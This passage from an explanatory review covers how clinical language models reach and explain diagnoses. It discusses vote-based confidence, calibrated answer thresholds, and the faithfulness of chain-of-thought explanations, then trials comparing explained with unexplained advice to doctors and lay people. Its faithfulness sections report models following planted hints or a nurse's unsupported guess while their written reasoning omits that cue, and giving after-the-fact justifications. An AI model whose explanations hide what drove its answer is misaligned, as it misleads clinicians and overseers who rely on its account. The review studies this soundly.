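Samples can also agree on a wrong answer when a patient is unusual. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. The best models of late 2024 scored about 50%, below the physicians' average of 66%, and the models' samples agreed far more than this accuracy justified. On 20 of the questions, most of the five physicians were wrong. On eight of those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of 15 runs. Checking whether samples agree would not reliably flag such cases, and sending them to a doctor might not have helped either.

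Agreement is an even weaker sign of correctness when a system is designed to produce it. Wang and colleagues used a system that shows the model its earlier answers along with retrieved documents, tells it to move towards agreement, and asks again until all eight answers match. On MedQA, agreement in the final round distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.512, compared with 0.677 for agreement in the first round. The answers were wrong for 13.4% of the questions on which the samples agreed immediately and 58.2% of those settled in the fourth round. A hospital that uses such a system should therefore record the first answers and the number of rounds as well as the final tally.

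Wang and colleagues looked for errors within the unanimous group using signals other than the answers themselves. Measuring whether the conclusions of the eight explanations supported one another gave an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA. The share of samples that kept the answer when given retrieved counter-evidence gave 0.642. Combining the two measures gave 0.685, and adding token probabilities raised it to 0.730. The combined score is useful for ranking cases that have the same entropy, but it would still often put a right answer and a wrong one in the wrong order.

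They then used the combined score from the explanations and the counter-evidence to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The method needs calibration questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, it counts the questions that pass, *n*, and the errors among them, *E*, and computes the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the chosen limit α:

*p* = Pr[Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *E*]

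Suppose 100 questions pass a threshold and eight of the answers are wrong. If the true error rate were at the limit of 15%, the chance of seeing eight or fewer errors would be about 3%. The procedure accepts a threshold only if this chance is small enough, and when it tries many thresholds, the chance must be smaller still.

With the error limit set at 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. This means it answered about 320 of every 1,000 MedQA questions, about 29 of them incorrectly. More calibration questions raised the share of unanimous questions answered to 89%. With a limit of 10%, the system answered only 22% of them, even with the extra calibration questions. The guarantee applies to the average error rate, not to individual patients. It holds only while new questions resemble the calibration questions, so a hospital would have to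 recalibrate when its mix of patients changed.

The system can give the clinician the counter-evidence and the record of disagreement for each case it refers. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find this material useful.

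## How explanations are generated, and whether they are correct and faithful

When every sample gives the same wrong answer, the clinician has only the explanation to judge it by. A medically sound explanation can help her do this, and one that accurately describes what produced the answer can help the hospital trace an error.

### Where an explanation comes from

Developers and researchers use the word "explanation" for five different kinds of text, and the doctor treating the man with chest pain might be reading any of them.

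The model may write its reasoning before its answer. That reasoning can shape the answer, but it need not. The words "probable heart attack" in the nurse's note may have made the answer almost certain before the model wrote anything, in which case the paragraph about the electrocardiogram would change nothing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model computes along many paths at once, while a sequence of sentences can follow only one. In their example, a chain of thought gave one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct length of 13 in a later step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer from the model's.

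A justification written after the answer cannot have caused it. If a doctor asks "Why?", the model continues a text that already contains the diagnosis, and it is likely to write something that supports that diagnosis. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a memorised shortcut for numbers of roughly that size, but when explaining its answer it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. In some systems, one model explains another model's prediction, so the explaining model had no part in producing the answer.

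The order of a ranked differential diagnosis may differ from how often the model would name each disease over many samples, and the lower entries may be there only because the prompt asked for five. Showing these alternatives still makes the answer look more open. Arya Rao and colleagues found that models did worse on this list than on the final diagnosis. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for 32 models tested on difficult blood cancer cases. The models averaged 67% for their diagnoses and 44% for their reasoning about the alternatives, which was the weakest part of every model's score.

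A system that searches guidelines or journals can attach references to its claims, which the doctor can then check. But the model's answer may have come from its training, with matching documents cited afterward. To find out whether a document affected the answer, someone would have to remove it and repeat the question.

The fifth text is a summary of reasoning that the user cannot see. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, note that the developers of the leading reasoning models withhold the full chain of thought. A summary can leave out an important sentence, and the doctor cannot check it against the original. Withholding the full reasoning also prevents outside researchers from grading it for some of the best models, so Braitsch and colleagues had to leave the GPT-5 and Gemini series out of that part of their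 study.

### Prompts that imitate a doctor's reasoning

A doctor can check an explanation more easily if it follows a method she knows. In an experiment published in 2024, physicians wrote prompts that told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate four methods of diagnosis. Intuitive reasoning matches the main findings to a familiar disease, and analytical reasoning uses knowledge of how diseases affect the body. Differential diagnosis lists the possible diseases and narrows them down, while Bayesian reasoning starts with how common each disease is and adjusts its probability with each finding. Each prompt contained two worked examples. The test questions came from the US medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed.

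| Style of reasoning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytical | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did clearly worse with the analytical and differential prompts. None of GPT-4's scores differed significantly from its score with the ordinary prompt, so a hospital could have had explanations in a familiar form with little or no loss of accuracy.

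The physicians proposed that clinicians use these explanations to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. Two of them looked for false statements and faulty logic in 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis explanations, without seeing the questions or knowing which answers were right. They found problems in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. If 22 of 100 answers are wrong, as GPT-4's overall score suggests, a doctor who found problems at the same rates would find them in the explanations for about 14 wrong answers and 14 right ones. Finding a problem would raise the chance that the answer is wrong from 22% to about 50%, and finding none would lower it to about 11%. The check is therefore useful but far from conclusive. The 18% is also uncertain, because the same results give an average of 0.11 errors per explanation for right answers, and the average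 should be at least 0.18 if 18% of those explanations contain an error.

GPT-4's accuracy stayed steady across the prompts. The physicians suggested that it may have reached its answers in much the same way each time and written them up in whatever style the prompt requested. If so, it differs from doctors, who reason differently when they change method. The cases may also have contained too little information for any method to do better.

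### What physicians find when they grade explanations

In the best-known early evaluation, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 207 quiz questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each in its own section. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could refer to the journal's official explanation, graded each section as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

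GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, about the same as physicians without reference materials (77.8%). But 35.5% of its right answers (about 60 of 169) came with a flawed explanation. The most common flaws were errors in reading the image, which appeared in 27.2% of right answers, compared with 12.4% for errors in reasoning and 8.9% for errors in medical knowledge. In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

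Each specialty had one physician grader, and graders who scored higher on the quiz tended to find more flaws. The specialties also differed in difficulty, but the pattern suggests that weaker graders overlook errors and that the 35.5% figure may be too low. A doctor on a ward would have a harder task than these graders because she would not have the official explanation.

Models newer than GPT-4V invent fewer facts, at least when answering everyday questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians rated the replies of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. In 150 ratings per model, the physicians flagged an invented fact once for Claude and never for the other two.

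Recent evaluations have examined whether models' reasoning is coherent on harder cases. Braitsch and colleagues scored 1,008 chains of thought from 17 models with an adapted version of R-IDEA, a rubric used earlier to compare language models with physicians. It awards up to four points for summarising the case and up to two each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. The average score was 8.2 out of 10, and 91% of the chains scored at least six, the usual threshold for high-quality reasoning. A separate check found reasoning errors in 8.8% of the chains, none of them likely to harm a patient directly. Yet the best of all the models tested scored 68% overall on the cases, and the average was 56%.

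Much of the gap came from information the models never requested. They had to ask for test results one at a time, and in the last of three rounds they obtained only 26% of what was available, often missing the genetic results that determine treatment. A model can reason well from the results it has and still reach the wrong conclusion because it didn't request the others. A doctor who reads the model's explanation will find little to object to unless she notices which tests are missing.

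Those high marks may also be too generous. Braitsch and colleagues used a language model as judge for their benchmark and checked it against one experienced haematologist. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of such judges by giving four language models 142 outputs that physicians had marked as failures, along with the correct diagnosis and the scoring rubric. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the failures, two other models passed 57% and 89%, and a medically trained model passed every one it scored. These were small or old models, and a stronger judge would probably do better, but a language model's grade is not equivalent to a physician's.

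The physicians in the same study gave 5,600 scores to explanations of 40 rare cases, each presented in five versions with progressively fewer clues. As the clues disappeared, GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95% to 32.5%, but its writing got only slightly worse. For the versions with the fewest clues, the physicians scored its diagnostic precision at 0.45 out of 1 and its communication at 0.88. The depth of the justification correlated more strongly with a correct diagnosis (0.69) than the quality of the writing did (0.48), though GPT-4o-mini could also justify a wrong diagnosis at length.

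Explanations can also be true but incomplete. *MedGuideX* (2026), which presents a nine-billion-parameter model trained on clinical guidelines, compares models' explanations with reasoning steps that clinicians had written for the same cases, and reports that GPT-5 covered 50.8% of those steps and the new model 62.8%. Two physicians then compared the two models' explanations for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. They judged the new model's explanation more complete in 36 comparisons and GPT-5's in three. The selection of cases favoured the new model, so the margin is weak evidence of which is better in general. The comparisons do show that two explanations for the same correct diagnosis can differ a great deal in what they leave out.

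The studies are hard to compare because each uses its own scale. In *ASCENT* (2026), a single physician rated explanations for 20 problems from 1 to 3. Every model averaged at least 2 on every criterion, but this result depends on one person and a coarse scale. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) tries to define each score clearly enough to separate minor errors from dangerous ones. For the validity of reasoning steps, the lowest score goes to errors that invalidate the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment, while a score of 3 allows one or two questionable inferences that leave the main conclusion intact. Raters judge whether each step is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, because diagnosis rarely permits strict logical proof.

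### Planting a cue and looking for it in the explanation

None of these grades shows whether an explanation is faithful. The most common test of that works as follows.

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that a colleague favours option B.
3. Ask again, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
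4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue.

If the answer switched because of the cue and the explanation cites only the patient's symptoms, it has left out the deciding factor.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's explanations mention what influenced its answers. As Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models by adding an explicit answer to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning models may still mention such influences more often than ordinary models do.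 In another experiment cited by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

Afolabi and colleagues ran both versions on 100 MedQA questions. The position of the correct answer no longer had much effect on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when a plain hint such as "The correct answer is option B" was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of the other two almost never did. A program counted the mentions by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed some subtle ones.

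A model that follows such a hint is arguably doing what the user wants. Misleading information in a medical record is a more realistic problem, because one doctor's mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it reads as established fact. Linzmayer and Elhadad added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. In one version, the sentence was a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option. In another, it simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4 and two models whose full reasoning can be read, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the response a user would see mentioned the added sentence.

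| | Small DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Of responses not mentioning the evidence, share that chose the wrong option | 9% | 15% | 2% |
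| Of responses not mentioning the assertion, share that chose the wrong option | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence, and the responses mentioned it less often. For GPT-5.4, the last rows imply that about 53 of every 100 responses followed the assertion without mentioning it (61% of 87), compared with about one in 100 for the evidence. So a doctor can't conclude that a doubtful claim had no effect just because the response doesn't mention it.

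An assertion attributed to a medical authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, compared with only four points when the same assertion was attributed to the patient. The nurse's "probable heart attack" is an unsupported assertion from a professional, which is close to the combination that misled the models most and appeared least in their explanations. But real records are longer and messier than a multiple-choice question with one sentence added at the end, so a model might give a stray remark in a record more or less weight.

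The withheld reasoning was much more informative than the responses. In the two models with open reasoning, the planted sentence was missing from only 2% to 19% of the chains of thought. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a small language model look for answers that had been steered by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers, it detected 46% of the steered ones from gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought and at most 18% from any model's visible response. After the researchers told it what to look for, the figures rose to 78% and 32%. They based this advice on the same data, so the higher figures are probably optimistic. Hospitals that use commercial models can usually examine only the response.

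### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the cue test counts every omission as a misrepresentation. Any explanation in words must leave out most of what happened inside the model, and one that leaves out the cue may be incomplete but still describe other factors that mattered. When they replaced chains of thought that had failed the cue test with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of cue. In those cases, the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the cue.

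They also tested whether more samples would bring the cue to light. If *n* samples followed the cue and *c* of them mentioned it, the chance that at least one of *k* samples picked at random mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two of ten samples mention the nurse's note, a doctor who reads one explanation has a 20% chance of seeing it, and one who reads five has a 78% chance. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the average for one small Gemma model reached almost 90% with 16 samples, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. For cues hidden in formatting or data tags, extra samples hardly helped. A hospital that already draws ten samples for a vote could search all ten explanations for such mentions at little extra cost, though nobody seems to have tried this on medical cases.

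Linzmayer and Elhadad found evidence, using medical questions, that a planted sentence can affect a model's answer through its written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention that sentence. They took 40 chains of thought in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the wrong answer suggested by the planted sentence without mentioning it. They cut each chain at several points, pasted the first part after a copy of the question without the planted sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the pasted reasoning. When the planted sentence had contained fabricated evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the chain. When it had merely asserted the answer, this happened about 70% of the way through, which may partly reflect the ordinary tendency of a chain to settle on an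 answer near its end.

The reasoning in these chains therefore had some bearing on the answers, and it is a valid objection that one omission does not make an explanation worthless. But this is less reassuring for a doctor than for a researcher. If the nurse's guess swayed the diagnosis, an explanation that omits it leaves out what the doctor most needed to know, even if the rest is accurate.

### Deleting and altering the reasoning

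Other tests keep the question the same and change the model's written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and later studies followed their approach.

- Cut the chain of thought short and make the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps were not needed.
- Insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably ignored that step.
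- Replace the whole chain with dots. If accuracy holds up, the model gained from the extra computation and not from the content of the reasoning.
- Reword the chain. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing the chain of thought with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it did not reduce accuracy. The effects of cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, probably because a model that can answer without written steps relies on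 them less.

By that logic, much of the reasoning that current models produce on medical exam questions they can easily answer should make no difference. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, an audit of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They shortened chains of thought, deleted steps, substituted key words and changed the order. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models, and the median change was about zero. Asking the models to reason step by step did not generally make them more accurate than asking for the answer alone.

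Xu and colleagues also edited the questions by changing "acute" to "chronic", changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or giving the patient a very different age. They then checked whether the new reasoning reflected the change. In 73% of cases, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a Llama model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

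Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found it still defensible for 98.5% of them. The problem is the explanation, which could describe a fever that the doctor's patient does not have. The 73% figure comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Current leading models probably handle the details of a question more accurately. For GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the audit covered only the answers, because the researchers had not stored the models' reasoning.

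Another test is to delete the facts that an explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* had six models name the main clinical concepts behind each answer to 150 MedQA questions, then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), and lower when a model gave the same answer across repeated runs. Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the passages that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini had quoted in their reasoning, and only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

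These low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. If a model bases a diagnosis of aortic dissection on both the back pain and the arm readings, deleting either one may leave the diagnosis unchanged, and the test would then wrongly count both findings as unused. Exam questions often contain several findings that point to the same disease. Chance can also distort the comparison between right and wrong answers, because an answer in which the model has low confidence may change on a second run whatever the researchers delete.

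When Afolabi and colleagues removed passages, the models' overall accuracy fell by one to five points, so more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They nevertheless conclude that the removals helped more often than they harmed, because they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. Each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to begin with.

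Explanations may be more faithful on harder questions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, the cited concepts affected the answer more often on questions that most of the models got wrong, although there were only 23 such questions. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' similar argument that a model must use its written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them. If so, tests on exam questions underestimate how much the written reasoning would affect the answer in a difficult case, which is where a doctor is most likely to read it closely.

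### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

Some researchers reply that a doctor does not need a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying a similar case from its training and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification does not describe what the model did, but it can still help the doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Similarly, Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative if it does not drive the answer, and point out that it may still help a reader check that answer.

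The reply is strong where the explanation makes claims that the doctor can check. In the chest-pain case, she can confirm the man's age, blood pressure and electrocardiogram changes from his record. She can also look up the claim that a difference in blood pressure between the arms means nothing in older people and find that it is wrong here. She can do all this without knowing what happened inside the model. The review of 100 GPT-4 explanations also suggests that false statements are more common when the answer is wrong.

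But checking an explanation against the record covers only what the explanation contains. Suppose the model had written that the man is 62, has long-standing high blood pressure, and has chest pain with changes on his electrocardiogram, but had not mentioned his arms. Every statement would match the record, and the diagnosis would still be wrong. To catch the error, the doctor would have to read the record herself and look for what the explanation had left out, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save her.

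Barez and colleagues also object that an unfaithful explanation can hide systematic errors that show up only when someone examines how the model reached its answer. If the nurse's note produced the diagnosis and the explanation cites only the electrocardiogram, the doctor may think the nurse and the model reached the same conclusion independently, when the model only repeated the nurse's guess. The hospital's engineers might also spend weeks on how the model interprets electrocardiograms while the notes continue to cause errors for other patients.

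Many developers treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how the model works. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI (40%) relied on the reasoning in this way, for example to diagnose a model's errors, compared with about 22% of all the papers.

Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields people can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, and often don't do the same for a model. This is their response to the objection that doctors rationalise too, and that nobody demands a faithful account of a doctor's thinking. They add that training can teach a model, even unintentionally, to keep its written reasoning separate from what drives its answers.

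An explanation with true and checkable claims is useful to a doctor deciding about one patient even if it is unfaithful, provided that she also looks for what it omits. But it is weak evidence of what caused an error, so a hospital investigating one should repeat the researchers' test on the case itself, by deleting "probable heart attack" from the nurse's note and running the question again. This takes one more call to the model, or ten if the answer varies between samples, but someone has to suspect the note first, and the explanation gives them no reason to.

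## Experiments comparing explained with unexplained advice

A doctor can check the claims in an explanation, but she may not, and reading them may lead her to a worse decision. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to give some people the AI's advice alone and others the advice with an explanation. If everyone reads explained advice, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

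Five experiments large enough to be useful have compared medical advice with and without written explanations. Their participants ranged from experienced radiologists to people with no medical training, and their results look contradictory at first.

### Radiologists and three kinds of output

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested the most experienced group, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. They asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had one or two CT or MRI images and a description of about 55 words. The radiologists typed their diagnoses without a list of options.

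The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw unedited output, including its errors, from an early-2024 version of GPT-4. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

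| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (first entry) | 80% |
| Gain in accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| 95% interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

The group given step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the true advantage could be large or close to zero.

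The labels also exaggerate the contrast, since the experiment is closer to comparing short explanations with long ones than to comparing no explanation with some. A 63-word output has room for a brief argument, and the printed example of a "bare" diagnosis mentions the mass in the patient's eye and the spread to her liver and spine before it gives the diagnosis, probable melanoma. The step-by-step example gives the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the supporting findings, so it reads as a justification written after the answer.

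A more serious problem is that the groups received different diagnoses. GPT-4 answered a separate prompt for each format, and it was right on 16 of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format and on 15 in the bare format. Suppose 91% of radiologists adopt a right diagnosis when the model offers it. The additional right case then raises average accuracy by about 4.5 points if no radiologist would have found the diagnosis after seeing a wrong one, and by about two points if half would have. Better advice could therefore account for a sizeable part of the 7.2 points.

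Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The step-by-step group's odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times those of the bare-diagnosis group. Second, they kept only the cases on which the language model was right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the bare-diagnosis group 89.6% and the list group 95.8%. The gap between the first two could be due to chance. The percentages suggest that eight of the 20 cases were kept, and with scores this high the language model was probably right on all eight. If so, the second check cannot show whether an explanation helps a doctor catch an error.

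Other adjustments also weaken the result. Spitzer and colleagues report that the advantage over the diagnosis alone was 7.0 points and no longer significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills, although the same figures appear beside another comparison and may be misplaced. Adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the advantage to 2.5 points. This last adjustment may go too far, because length is part of what makes a step-by-step explanation different.

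### Whether the radiologists caught more errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's mistakes. The table gives the share of radiologists whose diagnosis matched the model's.

| Model's output | Bare diagnosis | List of five, first entry | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
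| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The results support the conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the wrong diagnoses given without it in the bare format. These rates come from only four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format, five in the bare format and seven at the top of the lists, so a single unusual case could change them considerably.

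Most of the 7.2-point advantage came from cases that the model got right. The model was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step diagnoses, and radiologists adopted at least 90.8% of those right answers. It was right in 75% of cases with bare diagnoses, and radiologists adopted at most 90.1% of those. Right diagnoses that radiologists adopted therefore made up at least 72.6% of all answers in the step-by-step group and at most 67.6% in the other. This difference accounts for at least five points of the advantage, so better detection of wrong diagnoses can account for at most 2.2 points.

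Errors in the step-by-step explanation also seem not to have affected the radiologists. They adopted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was wrong than when it was right. They may have compared the proposed disease with the images and only glanced at the text.

The list produced the worst results, although doctors are trained to think in lists of possible diagnoses. Its first entry was wrong in seven cases. In three of these, the second entry was right, yet most radiologists still chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about diseases that are not on it. That may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why a doctor would overlook the second entry. The finding is relevant to voting because Tamo and colleagues' system for intensive care patients returns a ranked list of five diagnoses, with a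 paragraph of reasoning for each.

### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, the lead author gives the two main results as about 13% and about 21%, which match the preprint's more exact figures. Xu, Gao and colleagues, who audited models' written reasoning, are a different team.

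In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI, an image classifier, was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant. Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same label, or an explanation that GPT-4V wrote after the classifier had made the prediction.

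Without AI, the participants were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or removed.

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised participants' scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. Their overall score was still higher with the explanation because the AI was right 83.3% of the time, but the overall differences between the four kinds of help could be due to chance. With every kind of help, participants on average did worse than the AI alone.

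GPT-4V's explanations misled people by loosely applying real criteria to support the classifier's diagnosis. They rarely invented features. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V noted that one half did not match the other. Asymmetry is a sign of melanoma, but someone with no training cannot tell how much is suspicious.

Three dermatologists rated how correct the explanations were and how much they would help with a diagnosis. When the AI was right, lay people followed its advice more readily with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map or a poor set of similar images. When the AI was wrong, their confidence also matched their accuracy less closely with written explanations, so a patient may arrive at the clinic confident in a wrong diagnosis.

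### Physicians on a much harder task

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's predictions were right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

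Written explanations helped the physicians least. Their first diagnosis improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation. But the 95% interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. The result gives no reason to expect that adding an explanation to the prediction helps these physicians, but it is too uncertain to show that it harms their performance.

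Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient and suggest that physicians check the AI against their own knowledge, whereas lay people form their opinion from the explanation.

That may be true, but the experiment could not have shown much harm. About 38 physicians saw each kind of explanation, and each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, which makes roughly 95 answers per kind. If the physicians would have been right on 11.5% of those without help, bad advice could have turned only about 11 right answers into wrong ones. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis relied on bad advice, but her accuracy didn't change. To detect that, the researchers would have had to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer, as Spitzer and colleagues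 did.

The physicians also often failed to put right advice first. Their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases with AI, so they put the AI's prediction first in at most about four in ten of the cases where it was right. They often listed it second or third, which probably explains the larger gain on the measure that counts lower-ranked diagnoses. People who adopt less than half of the good advice as their first choice will also adopt less of the bad, which need not mean that they can tell the two apart.

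To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she was wrong on every photograph the AI got wrong, and found more deferential people among the students than among the physicians. This comparison is fairer than one with lay people doing an easier task, but the measure doesn't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge. At 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would still get all of those two or three photographs wrong about three times in four, and would count as deferential. Students who know less dermatology would be counted as deferential even more often.

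One result does favour written explanations for physicians. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had a written explanation (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08), and the advantage held when the AI was wrong. In a clinic, a doctor who recognises that she is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist. Physicians in the experiment had neither option, so it could not show whether better-calibrated confidence would have helped patients.

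### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half answered on their own first, then saw the output and answered again. The other half saw the photograph and the output together, answered, and then answered again with the output hidden. All participants made two decisions and had received the same information by the end.

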